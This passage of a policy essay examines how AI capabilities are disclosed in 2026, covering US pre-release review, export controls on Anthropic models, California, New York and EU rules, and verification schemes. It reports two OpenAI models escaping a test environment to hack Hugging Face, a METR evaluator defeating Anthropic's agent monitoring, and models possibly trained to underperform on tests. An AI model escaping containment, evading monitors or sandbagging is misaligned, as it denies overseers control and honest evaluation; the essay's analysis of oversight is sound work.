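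Critics say that such announcements are also advertising. When Mythos was announced, the Chinese technology commentator Cyber Zen Heart wrote that the "too strong to make public" story reflected both real concern about safety and an interest in high prices. A ChinaTalk reader more bluntly accused Anthropic of spreading fear to prepare for its sale of shares. Critics gained another argument in November, when Anthropic's shares opened about 7% higher after Amodei's essay appeared, according to *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026).

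The reply is that Anthropic gives up a lot to take these measures. In a comment on StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, Roger Dearnaley pointed out that Anthropic was not only delaying but also moving many researchers from building models to safety work. Amodei writes in his essay that more than 100 are now moving, in addition to dozens who had moved in recent months. He also writes that Anthropic has often given up revenue or part of its lead for the sake of its mission.

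The rise in the share price suggests that investors did not expect to lose money from the delay. This weakens the argument that Anthropic must be sincere because the delay costs it so much, but it does not show that the delay was insincere.

Amodei would probably not deny that Anthropic wants publicity, because his strategy depends on it. He asks people who accept a job at Anthropic to tell the companies they turned down which of its safety practices persuaded them, and says those companies then become much more interested in the practice. On this view, restraint spreads through a good reputation. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, accepts that this sometimes works and that Anthropic sometimes, but not always, does the right thing to its own disadvantage. He objects that Anthropic also has to race to stay influential, which makes everyone else race too, and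 that its safety standards are still far too low to justify racing.

Competitors can't see when Anthropic starts training a model, but the company has let evaluators from METR, SecureBio and Accenture work inside it with what it calls "employee-like access". The evaluators may be able to say in January whether Anthropic actually delayed training, and whether the security work was finished by the time training began.

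## Telling the US government first: the pre-release arrangements of 2026

Anthropic chose on its own to brief US officials on Claude Mythos Preview before the public heard of it. In June 2026 President Trump proposed making such briefings routine for the most capable models, under a scheme the White House called voluntary. Within four weeks, officials had made Anthropic withdraw two models and asked OpenAI to limit the launch of one of its own.

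### The order of 2 June

American officials had tested unreleased models before. NIST had made agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI in 2024, and the government announced similar ones with Google, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that the NIST agreements did not provide for public transparency about the tests.

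Trump set out the new scheme in Executive Order 14409, which the Federal Register published as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). It has three steps:

1. Agencies develop classified tests of a model's hacking and defensive abilities, and the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides whether it is a "covered frontier model".
2. The developer may give the government access for "up to 30 days" before it plans to release the model "to other trusted partners".
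3. The developer and the government choose those partners together, partly to strengthen the cybersecurity of critical infrastructure.

Some summaries, including one by the law firm King & Spalding, describe the 30 days as ending at public release. Under the order, the period ends when the partners get the model, so the public may wait longer. EDUCAUSE's *President Trump Signs Executive Order on AI Innovation and Cybersecurity* reports that the draft order had asked for up to 90 days before public release, and that officials shortened the period after companies objected that it would slow their products.

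Trump added that nothing in this part of the order authorised "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". He probably could not have created one by order alone. Just Security, a legal journal, pointed out that the president would need authority from a statute, and that the order invokes none. A developer could therefore decline to take part, which the Congressional Research Service lists as a possible gap in the scheme.

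### The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On 12 June, ten days after Trump signed the order, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic an "is-informed" letter, which the Commerce Department uses to tell a company that it needs a licence to export a particular item. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), Anthropic now needed a licence before giving any foreign person, including its own foreign employees, access to its Mythos and Fable models. The law firm called the step unprecedented. Anthropic switched off Fable 5 and Mythos 5 altogether, presumably because it could not check every user's nationality.

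The government did not publish the letter, so Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* relies on Anthropic's account, in which officials were worried about reported ways of bypassing the models' safeguards. Anthropic replied that other available models could already do what the bypass had shown, and that defenders routinely did such work. More than a hundred cybersecurity leaders made the same point in an open letter, according to the Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets*.

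The controls lasted 18 days. In late June the department let some "trusted" American organisations use Mythos 5, and on 30 June it lifted the licence requirement, according to a Reuters report carried by Aaj TV, *US lifts curbs on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models* (2026). Fable 5 was available worldwide again on 1 July, but Mythos 5 remained limited to approved American organisations. Lutnick wrote that Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks, report malicious activity and coordinate with the government on future models. Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* noted that it was not clear which changes or assurances had satisfied officials.

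Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the department's export control bureau, told a House committee in July that other agencies had not reviewed the decision and that the law did not require them to (S&P Global, 2026). According to an essay on the Harvard Law Review blog, export law did not fit the case well, partly because the bureau has said that potential access alone to controlled technology does not count as releasing it.

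Some observers doubted that security was the real reason. The administration had been quarrelling with Anthropic for almost a year over the company's limits on military use of its models, and in March the Pentagon had labelled it a supply-chain risk. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* suggested that the withdrawal might be another move in that quarrel. Officials' treatment of OpenAI counts against this, because they restricted its model two weeks later without any comparable dispute. But they only asked OpenAI, and they did so before the launch. Outsiders can't settle the question while the letter and the evidence behind it are secret.

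### GPT-5.6 and the choice of partners

In June, two White House offices asked OpenAI to give its next model, GPT-5.6, only to a small group of government-approved partners before releasing it more widely. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) called this the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before launch. OpenAI confirmed the arrangement on 26 June. According to the risk consultancy RANE (2026), the company objected to making such government control over access a "long-term default" but thought cooperating was the best way to reach a wider release.

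Anthropic had restricted access to Mythos in a similar way, but this time the government had a say in who got the model. Three weeks later CNBC reported, citing two unnamed people, that the administration was now deciding which organisations could use the newest models (*The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models*, 2026). The companies had previously made that choice themselves, Anthropic through Project Glasswing and OpenAI through a similar programme called Daybreak. A White House official told CNBC that the government does not approve private companies' releases.

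### Is it a licensing system?

Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, an article for the legal publication Lawfare, calls the result a de facto licensing system. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the left-leaning Center for American Progress, describes the framework as voluntary "in name only". A writer on the right had reached the same view earlier. In the Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026), the writer recalled predicting an involuntary approval regime when Trump signed the order, and thought the Fable and GPT-5.6 cases had confirmed the prediction.

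For 18 days in June, the description was literally true of Anthropic, which needed a licence to serve foreign customers. No known law required OpenAI to agree to the government's request about GPT-5.6. But officials made that request while the controls on Anthropic's models were still in place, and OpenAI could see that it might face similar controls if it refused. No developer is known to have refused such a request, so it is unclear how voluntary the system is.

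Both cases also happened before the framework existed. Agencies had until 1 August to write it, so in June officials were acting without agreed rules. A framework could have made their actions more predictable by specifying which models it covers and how long a review lasts. Conner's open questions include which models the framework covers, who has access to the document, and whether it forbids developers to share models with other governments. Under a normal licensing system, the answers would be public and applicants would have some way to appeal.

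### Secret rules

The agencies finished on time. Their seven-page "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models" is dated 31 July. White House staff went through it with invited companies on 4 August, while other companies had to guess at its contents, according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026).

Some of the framework's contents leaked. During the 30 days, only a limited number of government employees may use a model, which must stay in a high-security environment with detailed logs of who uses it. Officials from several agencies take part in the review (Axios' *Scoop*, 2026). Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) reported that the framework covers closed models, whose developers keep the weights to themselves, and explicitly does not restrict open models after their release.

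The nonprofit Protect Democracy requested the document under the Freedom of Information Act on 7 August and then sued (Allen's *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (2026)). In September the two sides agreed on a narrower list of records, including the framework itself, the names of the trusted partners and the legal authority for the scheme. On 30 October the Office of the National Cyber Director replied that all 30 records it had found, 60 pages in total, were exempt from disclosure (Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026)). It withheld the framework under exemptions for classified information, information that another statute makes secret, and privileged or deliberative documents. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reported the refusal in early November.

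Officials have good reasons to keep the tests secret. A developer who knew the questions could train a model to do well or badly on them, and a hostile government could learn which attacks worry the NSA most. These reasons hardly apply to the length of a review, the grounds for a decision or the list of partners. The Pentagon withheld the result of one HAWC flight for two weeks, but anybody could read about the programme and its budget. Under the framework, both the results and the procedure for reaching them are secret.

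A columnist at Semafor criticised this secrecy, noting that governments do not use secret methods to approve medicines and cars. The columnist also doubted that the White House was hiding much, because methods for evaluating frontier models are still at an early stage. If so, outside experts could help to improve the methods, but they would need access to them.

### The British testers

An allied government can check a model even when the public can't. Britain set up its AI Security Institute in 2023, and leading developers have let it test models before release. In September 2025, NIST described joint work in which American and British testers found security problems in OpenAI's and Anthropic's systems (NIST 2025). Both companies then published accounts of what they had fixed.

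A year later, Anthropic did not give the institute its new Mythos 5.1 model. Semafor's *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (2026) reported fears in Britain that only Washington would review frontier models in future. On 24 September Politico reported that the Office of the National Cyber Director had asked Anthropic and OpenAI to keep new models from the institute until the US government had tested them. A senior official said the White House wanted to secure American systems before sharing the models with partners. The official also gave another reason: "Because they're American companies". A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg (Stan, 2026, *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*).

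On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the administration had withdrawn the request and that American developers could again give the institute early access. The Straits Times carried the news from Reuters in *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). Reuters had not immediately received comment from the White House or either company.

A short wait need not have harmed independent checking, because if American testers went first and British testers followed before release, each could still catch what the other missed. Checking would suffer if the British needed American permission to test, because Washington could then withhold a model and the British could not challenge the American findings about it. The reversal reduced that risk, but the unpublished framework may still contain rules about foreign governments.

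Having a second tester in Britain became more valuable in November, when the Associated Press reported that staff at the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, a Commerce Department division that is supposed to be independent, had been asked to report informally to a White House office (PBS News' *AP sources* (2026)). Testers who answer to the White House may find it harder to publish a result that embarrasses it. British testers answer to their own government, which has less reason to protect an American company or policy.

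### Who knows first

News of a frontier model now reaches people in a different order from news of the HAWC flight.

| Order | HAWC flight, March 2022 | Covered frontier model under the 2026 order |
|---|---|---|
| First | The Pentagon and its contractor | The developer |
| Next | Possibly some members of Congress, and Russia if its sensors detected the flight | The US government, up to 30 days before the partners |
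| Later | | Trusted partners, and allied testers if the developer gives them access |
| Last | The public, after about two weeks | The public and rival governments, unless the developer announces the model earlier |

The Pentagon had ordered the missile, helped to run the test and owned the result. With AI, the government depends on a company to tell it what a model can do, and may learn of a capability only after the company's staff have used it for weeks. Confidential disclosure shortens that delay. The America First Policy Institute, which supports the order, argues that early access improves the government's knowledge of new capabilities and helps it protect infrastructure.

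Unlike a member of Congress who was privately briefed on the HAWC flight, an agency with access to a model can also use the technology itself. This helps with defence because officials can look for flaws in government networks before attackers have an equally capable tool. A new clearinghouse is meant to sort the findings and distribute repairs, whereas nobody used the two weeks of silence about HAWC to repair anything. Under the order, rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities may also get help.

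Thirty days is a short time to repair old systems, however. The Congressional Research Service also points out that the review would make federal systems an attractive target, because they would hold details of the most capable models and of the flaws those models find.

A rival might see the same 30 days as preparation for attack. The NSA spies on foreign networks as well as protecting American ones, and its director decides which models the review covers. Three days after signing the order, Trump directed the national security agencies in a separate memorandum to make the most advanced models "broadly available to national security professionals". From these facts, a Chinese analyst could conclude that American spies have a month to use each new model before Chinese defenders know what it can do. The order provides for limits on how the government uses a model during the review, but rivals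 can't read the limits or check that the government obeys them.

The AI arrangement compares least favourably with missile practice on this point. Russia could see for itself that the Minuteman had not flown, and the 1988 agreement gives each side at least a day's notice of a launch. China gets no notice of an AI review and has no way to observe one. No Chinese official is known to have called the reviews military preparation, so the danger is only a plausible inference. The British defence institute RUSI noticed the same change from an ally's position. Its *Gatekeeping the Frontier* describes the question of who may use frontier models as moving "from open politics into the narrower register of national security".

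The arrangement probably slows American developers slightly and Chinese ones not at all. A source familiar with the discussions told Axios that companies cooperate to stay in the government's "good graces", and that "China doesn't care about that". RANE warned that limits on American releases could give sales and technical progress to Chinese competitors. A 30-day wait is unlikely to do that by itself, especially since the developer can keep using the model internally. Sudden orders could do more damage. Foreign customers who lost Fable 5 overnight had a reason to consider a Chinese open model, which they can keep on their own computers whatever its developer or government later decides.

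Delays can change which American companies are ahead only if they are unequal, as they were in June, when Anthropic lost 18 days of sales on models it had already launched. A company that expects unequal delays may put effort into pleasing officials that it could have put into safety, although the same work can serve both aims.

Outsiders would have less to fear from these arrangements if someone independent oversaw the agencies that test the models. Aya Ibrahim of the AI Now Institute objected that if companies build harmful capabilities and governments use them, "we wouldn't know". Recent measures mostly add checks on the companies. A new federal task force, the Super Intelligence Force, told developers in October to report security incidents. On 3 December its chairs and company leaders set deadlines for a nonbinding accord, and companies are to hire external safety auditors by the end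 of the month, according to Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026). Those auditors could tell the public whether a developer keeps its promises, but not whether an agency that was supposed to be testing a model used it for something else. The public depends on Congress and the courts to find that out. Congress can question officials in closed session, and Protect Democracy can still contest in court the government's refusal to release the framework.

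## Models used only inside companies: disclosure rules and verification

Foreign sensors might detect a missile flight like HAWC's. An AI capability test leaves much less to detect, because it is a program running on a company's own servers, often the same ones that serve its customers.

### What shows from outside

Some of the work does leave traces. Satellites photograph data centres under construction, and analysts can roughly estimate a company's computing power from chip sales and electricity use. Training a frontier model takes a great deal of computing power. California's law, for example, covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. One chip doing 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, a realistic rate for Nvidia's widely used H100, would take about 8,000 years to do that many, so a developer would need 100,000 of them to finish in 29 days.

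Testing the finished model takes far less computing power. Claude Mythos Preview's attack on HAWK took about 60 hours and $100,000. If a chip costs $3 an hour to run, that would pay for about 550 chips for the full 60 hours, which is roughly 0.5% of the chips in a 100,000-chip data centre and too few for a satellite to distinguish from ordinary work.

Outsiders therefore depend on leaks, rumours and whatever the company chooses to publish. A leak gave competitors about eleven days' warning of Mythos, but the rumour that prompted OpenAI to work on the Navier–Stokes problem was wrong.

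Publishing a model's output, such as a mathematical proof that anyone can check by computer, can prove that the model has a capability, but not that it lacks one or that the developer has no stronger model in reserve. A missile that stays in its silo is easier to observe than anything in AI, so a delay in disclosing AI capabilities harms outsiders more than the same delay after a missile flight.

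### Will the best models stay inside?

Many researchers expect companies to keep some of their best models to themselves. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025, 11 of them current or former employees of frontier AI companies. Twenty gave a clear view on whether companies would release future models able to contribute meaningfully to AI research. Ten of them expected such models to stay internal, four expected public release, and six gave mixed answers, for example that it would depend on the company or on government intervention.

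The most common reason for expecting secrecy, given in 12 interviews, was that a released model would also speed up competitors. In ten interviews, people mentioned the shortage of computing power, since a chip that serves customers can't do research at the same time. One researcher guessed that $100,000 of computing might replace $1,000,000 of researchers' salaries. In six interviews, people mentioned security or the danger that others would copy the model.

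On the other side, participants in ten interviews cited money. A startup founder said that companies have to raise another $20 billion every year, so they need to show investors growing revenue. Participants in seven interviews raised the possibility that a government would intervene, and one participant imagined the FBI raiding the company.

These numbers are a rough guide at best, because the team invited 182 people but had only 25 participants, found some of them through personal contacts, and used an AI model to sort the answers into categories. The paper also reports that 17 of the 25 participants expected advanced coding and research systems to become increasingly reserved for companies or governments, a higher share than on the narrower question.

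Events since then don't fully fit either prediction. Anthropic withheld Mythos in April 2026 but had a successor on general sale by July. OpenAI solved the Navier–Stokes problem with a model it had not released. One participant expected companies to keep a larger model for themselves and sell smaller ones trained on its answers, so even frequent releases may reveal little about a company's best model.

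### California and New York

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), which has applied since January 2026, requires a company to publish a transparency report by the time it deploys a model. A large developer's report must include a summary of its assessments of catastrophic risk. According to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a company "deploys" a model when it makes the model available to a third party for use. Using a model only internally does not trigger the reporting duty, and neither does giving it to outsiders mainly so that they can evaluate it.

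A developer with more than $500 million in yearly revenue must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of its models. The summaries are due every three months, or on another reasonable schedule the developer specifies. Catastrophic risk here means a material risk of contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident of certain kinds. Officials must restrict access to the summaries, and the public can't obtain them under the state's public records law.

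Anthropic used Mythos internally for 42 days before announcing it. If a company's quarterly reporting dates are unrelated to its launches, the chance that one falls within a given 42-day period is a little under half. California may therefore easily learn about such a model from the news before it receives the company's report.

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act adopts most of these definitions. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version on 27 March 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Under the amending bill, New York Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), developers send the quarterly summaries to a new office in the Department of Financial Services, which must agree to any different schedule. The office may also consider further reporting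 or publication requirements, so New York could require more disclosure about internal models without passing another law.

### The European code

The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice is a voluntary way for companies to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act, which is binding. The safety chapter of *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) commits signatories to assess the most serious risks throughout a model's life, including before launch. Each signatory writes a safety framework and gives the EU's AI Office an unredacted copy within five business days of approving it.

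The framework has to include an estimate of when the company expects to have a model in a higher risk tier than any of its existing ones, so a regulator at least knows when to start asking questions. Neither state law requires this estimate, which can be a range of dates or a set of probabilities.

Under the provisions reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, a company gives the AI Office a detailed account of a particular model, called a Model Report, by the time it puts the model on the European market. It can send the report up to 15 business days later if it is acting in good faith and has sent an interim version. The report must also cover the model's use in developing other models, but the AI Office receives it only if the company launches the model in Europe.

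| | SB 53 | RAISE Act | EU Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status in early December 2026 | In force | Signed, in force from 1 January 2027 | Voluntary; the AI Act behind it is enforceable |
| Who receives the information | Office of Emergency Services | Office in the Department of Financial Services | EU AI Office |
| Regular reports on internal models | Risk summary every three months, or on the developer's own schedule | Risk summary every three months, or on an agreed schedule | Safety framework and forecast; full report only at market launch |
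| Deadline for serious incidents | 15 days; 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours; 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
| What the public sees | General framework, and a report once outsiders can use the model | The same | Summaries, where needed to assess or reduce risk |

### The first real incident

In July 2026 OpenAI confirmed that two of its models had got out of a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. California's AI safety law, SB 53, did not cover the break-in. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote the law, called the omission a mistake, and that Governor Gavin Newsom had vetoed a broader bill by Wiener before signing SB 53. The law counts an event as a critical safety incident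 only if it involves death or injury, catastrophic harm, or a model that deceives its developer in a way that makes catastrophe materially more likely.

Brando Benifei, who helped steer the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the incident from a company's blog post. Gao (2026) reported his complaint in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, an article for the Chinese business outlet Yicai.

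Regulators have since become more active. The EU's rules on AI models became enforceable on 2 August (Euronews, 2026, *EU rules on AI models become enforceable. What's going to change?*). The European Commission can now evaluate models before release, restrict access to them and fine companies up to 3% of worldwide turnover (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). By November the Commission was asking OpenAI and Anthropic how many incidents there had been and what the companies had changed (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). But the unit that evaluates models had only 36 staff when enforcement began (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*).

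In August, OpenAI asked California to amend SB 53 and expand its safeguards (Chen, *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*, 2026). On 18 November, the state announced its next steps towards mandatory safety standards and oversight (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026). Illinois has also passed a frontier AI law (AEI, *Regulating the Frontier*, 2026). Ziosi and colleagues argue in *Trust but Verify* (2026) that California's choices will affect AI policy elsewhere in the country and abroad.

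All these incident rules apply when something goes wrong, but the HAWC flight succeeded, as do most of the capability tests that would interest a rival. If nobody has been hurt, neither state law requires a developer to promptly tell anyone that an internal model has suddenly become much better at breaking into computer networks or designing other models. The federal pre-release review doesn't fill this gap, because it is voluntary and starts only when a company plans to give a model to outside partners.

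Officials also have few ways to check what companies send them. In *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation complained that the law has no systematic way to verify compliance, so enforcement would depend on press reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. In Europe, Uuk reports, three civil society groups pointed out in an open letter to EU leaders that the most demanding duties rest on companies' own declarations. The groups want the EU to be able to check claims about computing power and test results itself.

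### A proposal for regular reports

State officials receive summaries of risk assessments, but SB 53 doesn't specify what a company should tell them about the models. Charnock, Moreno and colleagues proposed an answer in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (April 2026). They define an internally deployed model by the tasks the company uses it for, which include AI research, writing training data, testing other models and maintaining the company's core systems. A model used for these tasks counts even if customers can also buy it.

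They sort the information into four categories.

| Category | Examples | Main benefit | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capabilities | Scores on AI research tasks; how the model differs from public ones; its share of internal computing | Outsiders can spot a sudden jump and judge the pace of progress | Competitors learn the company's strategy and may speed up |
| Usage | Tasks; how long the model works without human direction; how many changes to training a human expert reviews | Outsiders can judge how far an accident could spread | The company reveals its working methods, or attracts criticism for weak oversight |
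| Safety mitigations | Monitoring; attempts to defeat it; tests for misaligned behaviour | Experts can find weaknesses the company missed | Attackers, or the model itself, learn how to avoid the safeguards |
| Governance | Forbidden uses; who has access; what happens after an incident | Outsiders can see whether a few people control a powerful system | Staff may avoid looking for problems they would have to report |

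For most of these risks, Charnock and colleagues recommend giving the public an outline and giving regulators or trusted evaluators the sensitive details. A company could also tell auditors immediately how a new model is related to its other models, then publish that information after a short delay. They suggest a report every 90 days, or sooner if the company's use of its models changes significantly.

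If companies will not disclose everything, Charnock and colleagues would start with four questions. How do the capabilities of internal and public models differ? What safeguards are in place? What worrying behaviour does the company look for, and how would it respond? And how many changes to frontier model training does a human expert review? The first question would have been the most useful to ask about Mythos in March 2026.

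Figures on computing power are the most sensitive to disclose. If a company revealed that it had moved half its chips from customers to AI research, competitors might conclude that automated research had started to produce results and do the same. Charnock and colleagues would give such figures only to regulators, or to outsiders bound to confidentiality, and think the overall effect on racing would be minimal. That seems optimistic, given that OpenAI spent millions of dollars because of a false rumour. But a routine quarterly figure would probably alarm competitors less than a rumour, since they could compare it with the previous quarter's.

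The proposal's main weakness is that a company could understate what its models do, and nobody outside could tell. Charnock and colleagues acknowledge this, but think companies have little incentive to mislead, because a written record could embarrass them later. The risk of embarrassment deters companies only if someone eventually learns the facts.

Direct access gives much better evidence. David Rein of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, spent three weeks trying to defeat part of Anthropic's system for monitoring its internal agents and found several new vulnerabilities. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI have since given METR access to their most capable internal models for the first risk assessment to cover several companies.

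### The case against secrecy

Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, runs the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit that publishes AI forecasts. In *Training AGI in Secret Would Be Unsafe and Unethical* (2025), he argues against developing human-level AI in secret. When a company hides its best model, most of the people who could find out whether it is safe cannot study it. The few employees who know about it are under pressure to move fast and may have persuaded one another that their methods work.

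His other concern is that a model that can do the work of thousands of researchers may give the handful of people directing it an advantage over everyone else before legislators or voters know there is anything to discuss. Participants in the study by Field and colleagues most often raised the same two fears, concentrated power and progress accelerating in secret.

*AI 2027* (2025), a fictional scenario by Kokotajlo and his co-authors, illustrates how the public could be warned late. At one point, only the leading model's developers, the company's leaders and security staff, a few dozen American officials and a large number of Chinese spies know its full capabilities. The public later learns from a leaked memo that something is wrong. In reality, too, secrecy could keep voters uninformed for much longer than the rival it is meant to keep out.

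One reply is that METR and government testers can examine a model under a confidentiality agreement, without any public disclosure. This answers the safety argument fairly well if the outsiders are independent and numerous enough to catch what employees miss. It does much less to address concentrated power, because briefing a few officials adds them to the small group that controls the technology, while the public can't object to something it hasn't been told about.

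### The case for confidentiality

Companies have legitimate reasons to keep some information secret. A detailed account of how a model helped to train its successor could save a competitor months of work, and a description of the monitoring system would help anyone trying to evade it, including a misaligned model. Announcing a breakthrough also shows foreign intelligence services which weights are worth stealing.

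But a company can say what its model can do without saying how it built it. Charnock and colleagues make a similar distinction, saying that a company can usually describe the training methods meant to make a model behave well safely, but often can't do the same for specific safeguards. SB 53 and the RAISE Act allow companies to remove trade secrets and security details from what they publish. The company must then say what kind of information it removed, as far as it safely can, and keep the full version for five years.

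The risk of theft is a weaker reason to keep a model's capabilities secret than it seems. Secrecy doesn't protect the model's weights the way better security does. It only makes them a less obvious target, and a capable spy service probably already knows where to look.

The strongest argument against disclosure is that it helps rivals, because merely knowing that something is possible can start a race. Confidentiality does prevent this, at least for a while. But the information most likely to alarm a competitor, such as a sudden jump in a model's ability to do AI research, is also what a regulator most needs to know. This is a good reason to tell the regulator first, but it doesn't justify keeping the information from everyone.

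### Checking a rival without seeing its models

Two governments that had agreed to limit AI development would face a harder problem, since neither would let the other's inspectors copy its models. In *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), the computer scientist Yonadav Shavit proposed a way to verify the size of training runs:

1. Governments keep track of who owns large numbers of advanced AI chips.
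2. Now and then, each chip records a hash of the model weights it is working on. As with Anthropic's reports on software flaws, the hash reveals nothing about the weights.
3. The developer keeps a full record of its training, including data, settings and saved versions of the model.
4. Inspectors collect hashes from a sample of chips and check that the training record accounts for them. They can repeat short stretches of training to test whether the record is genuine.

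With enough samples, inspectors would probably detect an undeclared training run of forbidden size. But the method verifies how a developer trained its models, not what they can do. To test capabilities, the two sides could use a secure facility that both have inspected. The developer would bring the model, the inspectors would bring the tests, and only the scores would leave the building. A hash could confirm that the tested model was the one in the training record. The inspectors would still have to consider whether the developer had deliberately trained the model to do badly on the tests.

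Coe and Vaynman (2020) explain in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* why even a good procedure may not be enough. Inspections have to reveal enough for each side to trust that the other is complying, but not so much that the inspected state becomes easier to attack. Often no arrangement meets both conditions, and the two sides keep arming even though an agreement would save both money. One of their cases is Iraq after the 1991 Gulf War, where thorough inspections for forbidden weapons could also expose the regime to its enemies.

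The trade-off between verification and security is probably sharper with AI. A photograph of a missile silo helps an enemy aim at it without giving them the missile, whereas anyone who copies a model's weights has the model. Even a list of test scores could show a rival where it is behind. However, AI developers can use hashes and secure facilities to reveal a single fact while hiding the rest, which isn't possible when an inspector walks through a weapons factory. Whether this makes agreements easier depends on how secure these methods are, and nobody has yet tested them against a determined state.

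### Evaluators inside the labs

Amodei's essay of November 2026 deals with the easier domestic case. He wants Congress to require risk assessments and outside testing, place evaluators inside frontier labs, and let the government block risky training. He also proposes that a company wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

Resident evaluators would fill the main gap in SB 53 and the RAISE Act. They could see a new capability on the day an internal test revealed it, whether or not anything had gone wrong, and could compare the company's reports with its records. Because they are not competitors, they also avoid much of Coe and Vaynman's trade-off. But evaluators who spend years in a company's offices may come to share its views, and confidentiality agreements may stop them from warning anyone else. A law would need to specify whom they report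 to and prevent the company from dismissing them for unwelcome findings.

China would have little reason to trust evaluators who answer to the US government. An international agreement would need inspectors whom both sides accept, which again raises the problem of what the inspectors are allowed to see.

### How long could an agreement wait?

A delay defeats an agreement if the cheater gains a decisive lead before the others can do anything about it. For the agreement to work,

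delay in reporting + time to check + time to respond < time until the lead is decisive.

A missile usually takes years to go from a test flight to deployment. HAWC was a prototype, and the Pentagon was still awarding the contract for its successor six months after the flight, so delaying disclosure by two weeks made no difference.

In AI the lead may become decisive much sooner. Suppose it takes 90 days, the upper end of the wait Amodei proposes. Two Anthropic researchers needed nearly a month to verify one of Mythos's cryptography results, so checking might take 30 days, and governments might need another 30 to decide what to do. That would leave 30 days for the delay. A quarterly report could arrive up to three months after the event, too late to be useful. If the lead became decisive in 60 days, there would be no time for any delay. These numbers are guesses, but they show how quickly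 the time available for a delay shrinks as AI research speeds up.

Evidence can also disappear during a long delay. Developers overwrite logs and replace models, so after a few months nobody may be able to reconstruct what a model could do on a given date. The EU's code requires companies to keep records of serious incidents for at least five years and technical documentation for ten years after a model's launch. *The Forensic Gap in AI Safety Laws* (LaRoche, 2026) argues that state laws are weaker on record-keeping because they require companies to report incidents but don't specify what evidence to keep.

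Inspectors have to be told in time to act, which under the assumptions above means within 30 days. The public can be told later, provided that the developer publishes a hash of its test results on the day of the test and keeps the records.

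## What formal models say about hiding capability in a race

Delaying disclosure gives inspectors less time and affects what competitors believe about one another. Several researchers have used game theory to study whether those beliefs make a race more or less dangerous. Some found that secrecy can make a race safer and others that it undermines restraint, mostly because they started from different assumptions.

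### Capability, safety and enmity

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, imagined teams competing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, a number between 0 and some maximum µ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. Precautions slow a team down, so its score is

score = c − s

and the team with the highest score builds its AI first. That AI works as intended with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. Only the winner's precautions matter.

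A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is enmity. An enmity of 0.4 means the team finds a rival's victory 40% as bad as a disaster (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021, *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*). A team's expected payoff is its own safety level, s, if it wins, and (1 − e) times the winner's safety level if it loses.

The maximum µ measures how much skill matters compared with risk-taking. When µ is small, a team can gain more by dropping its precautions than by being good at research.

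Armstrong and colleagues calculated what teams would do in equilibrium, when no team can gain by being the only one to change its safety level. They did this for teams that know nobody's capability (not even their own), teams that know only their own, and teams that know everyone's.

### A worked example with two teams

Suppose there are two teams, µ is 1, and enmity is at its maximum of 1. One team has a capability of 0.8. With enmity this high, that team is like a bidder at an auction. Its score corresponds to the bid, and its safety level corresponds to the profit it keeps if it wins.

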